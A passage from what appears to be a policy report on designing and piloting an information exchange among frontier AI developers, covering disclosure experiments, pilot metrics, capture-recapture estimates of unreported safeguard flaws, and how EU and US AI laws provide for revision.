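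| Will a rival exploit a release date? | That it would profit from doing so | Very little, since misuse is hard to see | Nothing can reverse it |
| Will members come to trust one another? | Almost nothing | Whether reports become franker | Slow to repair |

It is easy to underestimate how much of a problem the volume of reports could be. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. An office with only enough staff to read 25 notices would be unable to handle the number at the high end. Erben and colleagues also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

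The designer should settle the rule on release dates by analysis, because a pilot would probably not reveal misuse. A pilot is better suited to testing forms, deadlines and staffing.

### Experiments on reporting rules

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of an arrangement for AI developers to share evaluation results or report compute, so the nearest evidence comes from other fields. The Frontier Model Forum's claims about its first year have no comparison group, and the abandoned US proposal for quarterly compute reports never took effect.

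*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested voluntary disclosure in a laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, players should reveal their numbers. A player with a 5 will reveal it, so the guesser should take silence to mean 4 or less. That gives a player with a 4 a reason to reveal it as well, and so on down to 1. In the experiment, players often hid low numbers, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence.

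Developers know far more about one another than these players did, so the effect may differ in size for them. Its direction is still a reason for the host body to point out each empty field to recipients, who might otherwise assume that the missing result was ordinary.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. It tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors. Plants usually hired their own auditors to measure pollution. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the experimenters also paid auditors more for accuracy.

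Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants themselves reduced their pollution. This is good evidence for letting the host body assign and pay assessors. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much a central fund would achieve without the repeat measurements. Repeating a smokestack reading is also much easier than repeating three weeks of work on prompts.

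Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products under a regulator's supervision, sound closer to an AI pilot. The best-known evaluation, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), used differences in when financial start-ups entered Britain's sandbox, and found that entrants raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not entered. The extra capital benefited the companies, but the finding does not establish that the regulator wrote better rules or that customers were safer. Results from European AI sandboxes will take longer, since a deal in May 2026 extended countries' deadline for creating them to August 2027, according to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*.

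There are too few frontier developers to test an exchange by putting half of them in it and leaving the other half out. The host body could instead name a person to call in a randomly chosen half of its routine notices, while still sending every warning to every recipient. It could then compare how often recipients run a test after each kind of notice. With 20 notices in each group, only a large difference, such as 13 tests against 5, would stand out from chance.

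### A first-year pilot

Before the pilot starts, A, B and C should each write down their predictions and give them to someone outside the companies. Otherwise almost any result will look like a success. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Prediction for the year | Result that triggers a change | The change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault notices and known jailbreaks | 30 to 60 | Fewer than 15 | Interview staff about what they held back |
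| Time from a finding to the first warning | 3 days on average | More than 7 days | Shorten the form or the legal review |
| Notices that lead a recipient to run a test or repair something | One in three | Fewer than one in ten | Drop the items that nobody uses |
| Known uses outside the agreement | None | One | Suspend that category of information |

The exchange is only useful if recipients act on the notices, so whether they act is a more important measure than the number of notices sent, which a developer can raise by sending trivial ones. A month after each notice, the host body should ask recipients what they did with it, and an auditor should check a few of the answers against the recipients' own test records.

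**The first exchanges should carry little risk.** For the first six months, developers could share faults in test environments and attacks that are already public. If someone mishandles this information, the mistake will reveal a weakness in the procedure without disclosing anyone's next product.

**The host body should rehearse an urgent report.** It could invent a finding, such as a model that takes over a water plant's pumps, and give it to A's staff on a Friday evening. It would then time each step until someone at C has the test instructions and the government agency has confirmed receipt. Suppose A's lawyers take 20 hours, the host body takes 2, and nobody reads the message for another 30 because C's contact is on holiday. The easiest fix is to add a second contact at C. Every message should carry the word "exercise" so that nobody warns a real water company. The Frontier Model Forum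 also advises companies to test their escalation procedures and get to know outside partners before an incident.

**Planted errors can measure how well the checks catch false entries.** With A's consent, an independent person inserts 20 false entries in a copy of A's compute log. An auditor who knows only that some entries may be false examines all 20, mixed with many true ones. If the auditor catches 14, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%. The 300 random checks in the earlier example would have to rise to about 430 if the rate is 70%, or about 620 if it is 48%. Real deception may be harder to catch than planted errors, which are only as subtle as their inventor can make them. The false entries must stay in the copy, because sending them to a government could break the law.

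The members could test for missing reports in a similar way. Each developer would agree to hold back one harmless notice every quarter and leave it in a sealed file with an independent board member. If the host body notices 3 of the 12 gaps in a year, the chance of detection is about 25%, with an interval of 9% to 53%. That would be enough to sustain sharing in the basic version of the repeated game, which required 7.4%, but might not be enough in the closer race, which required 44%.

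**Expansion and closure also need set conditions.** A, B and C might add results from unreleased models only after two rehearsals have met the deadline, an auditor has found no misuse and the Justice Department has answered their request for a business review letter. They might close a category if it has changed nobody's decisions after two reviews. According to Ditta, ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research, manages its projects in a similar way. Its directors revise goals with the researchers during the work, and a project that keeps missing them has to change or end. Its projects produce more patents than those elsewhere in the Energy Department, though the kind of research it chooses may partly explain this.

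### Estimating what developers did not report

The host body cannot tell from a count of reports how many are missing. If outside testers look for the same kind of flaw in the same models, it can estimate the number using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

Suppose the developers report 40 flaws in their safeguards during the pilot. Outside testers, who have not seen that list, find 30. When the host body compares the lists, 12 flaws appear on both. The developers had therefore reported 12 of the testers' 30, or 40%. If the testers' flaws are typical, the 40 reported flaws are also about 40% of the total:

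total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 would remain that nobody has found or reported.

The method assumes that a flaw on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That will often be false, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the models really have 40 easy flaws and 210 hard ones:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
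|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 210 | 250 |
| Developers report | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Testers find | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 |

The lists are the same as before and the formula still gives 100, but there are actually 250 flaws, and the developers have reported only 16% of them. When both groups find the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low and the developers look more forthcoming than they are. The host body can reduce the problem by estimating easy and hard flaws separately, if it can tell them apart, and by hiring testers whose methods differ from the developers'.

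The estimate can also be too high. If testers avoid flaws they expect the developers to know about, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The same happens if two people describe one jailbreak so differently that the host body counts it twice. If the host body missed 3 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. The members should agree beforehand on when two reports count as the same flaw.

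Developers may also leave out a flaw either because they didn't know about it or because they knew and didn't report it. Of the testers' 30 flaws, 18 were missing from the developers' list. An auditor could look for those 18 in the developers' internal records. If 6 are there, the developers knew about 18 of the 30 flaws and reported 12, or two-thirds of what they knew. They had missed the other 12. Failing to report known flaws calls for better incentives or protection, while failing to find flaws calls for better testing.

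### How existing laws allow for change

The European Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act, as quoted in *AI Act Documents*, says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold as technology develops. These are rules that the Commission writes under powers granted by an existing law. Parliament or the member states can block one within three months, or six if they extend the period.

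A power to revise a rule does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Revising the threshold was supposed to be quicker than passing a new regulation, but the threshold has so far not changed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on an account of an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. By comparison, the EU needed a new regulation to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that this regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

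Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold annually, so the largest run would roughly double between reviews. But a company can time its development or disclosures around a fixed review schedule. An automatic rule could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, but then a developer could raise the threshold for everybody by announcing an enormous run. Erben and colleagues also propose publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds, so that a company does not discover halfway through a run that the rules have changed.

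California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The legislature has to pass any change. This protects companies from sudden changes, but a definition could stay out of date while legislators are busy with other work.

American states are also trying different rules for independent verification. California has a voluntary scheme, Illinois requires audits, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot in which the state can select up to five verification organisations. The three laws could allow the kind of local comparison that Sabel and Zeitlin recommend, if the states record the same measures. A federal law that overrode the states would be simpler for developers but would end the comparison early.

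**Expiry clauses** are meant to make a legislature reconsider a law, though it may do so for unrelated reasons or not at all. The US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats had a ten-year limit. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown over the budget. Congress revived it in November, at first only until the end of January. For six weeks, companies that shared new information were not protected by the law. Information they had shared earlier stayed protected under the law's terms.

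Because of the end-date problem in the repeated game, A, B and C should set no end date for the exchange and review it every six months, with the current rules continuing unless the members change them. An expiry date makes more sense for an exceptional power, such as permission to see another developer's unreleased results, which should lapse after a year unless the members renew it. The members should also be able to suspend a category within a day if someone misuses it. Any protection promised to the author of a report should continue even if the exchange ends.
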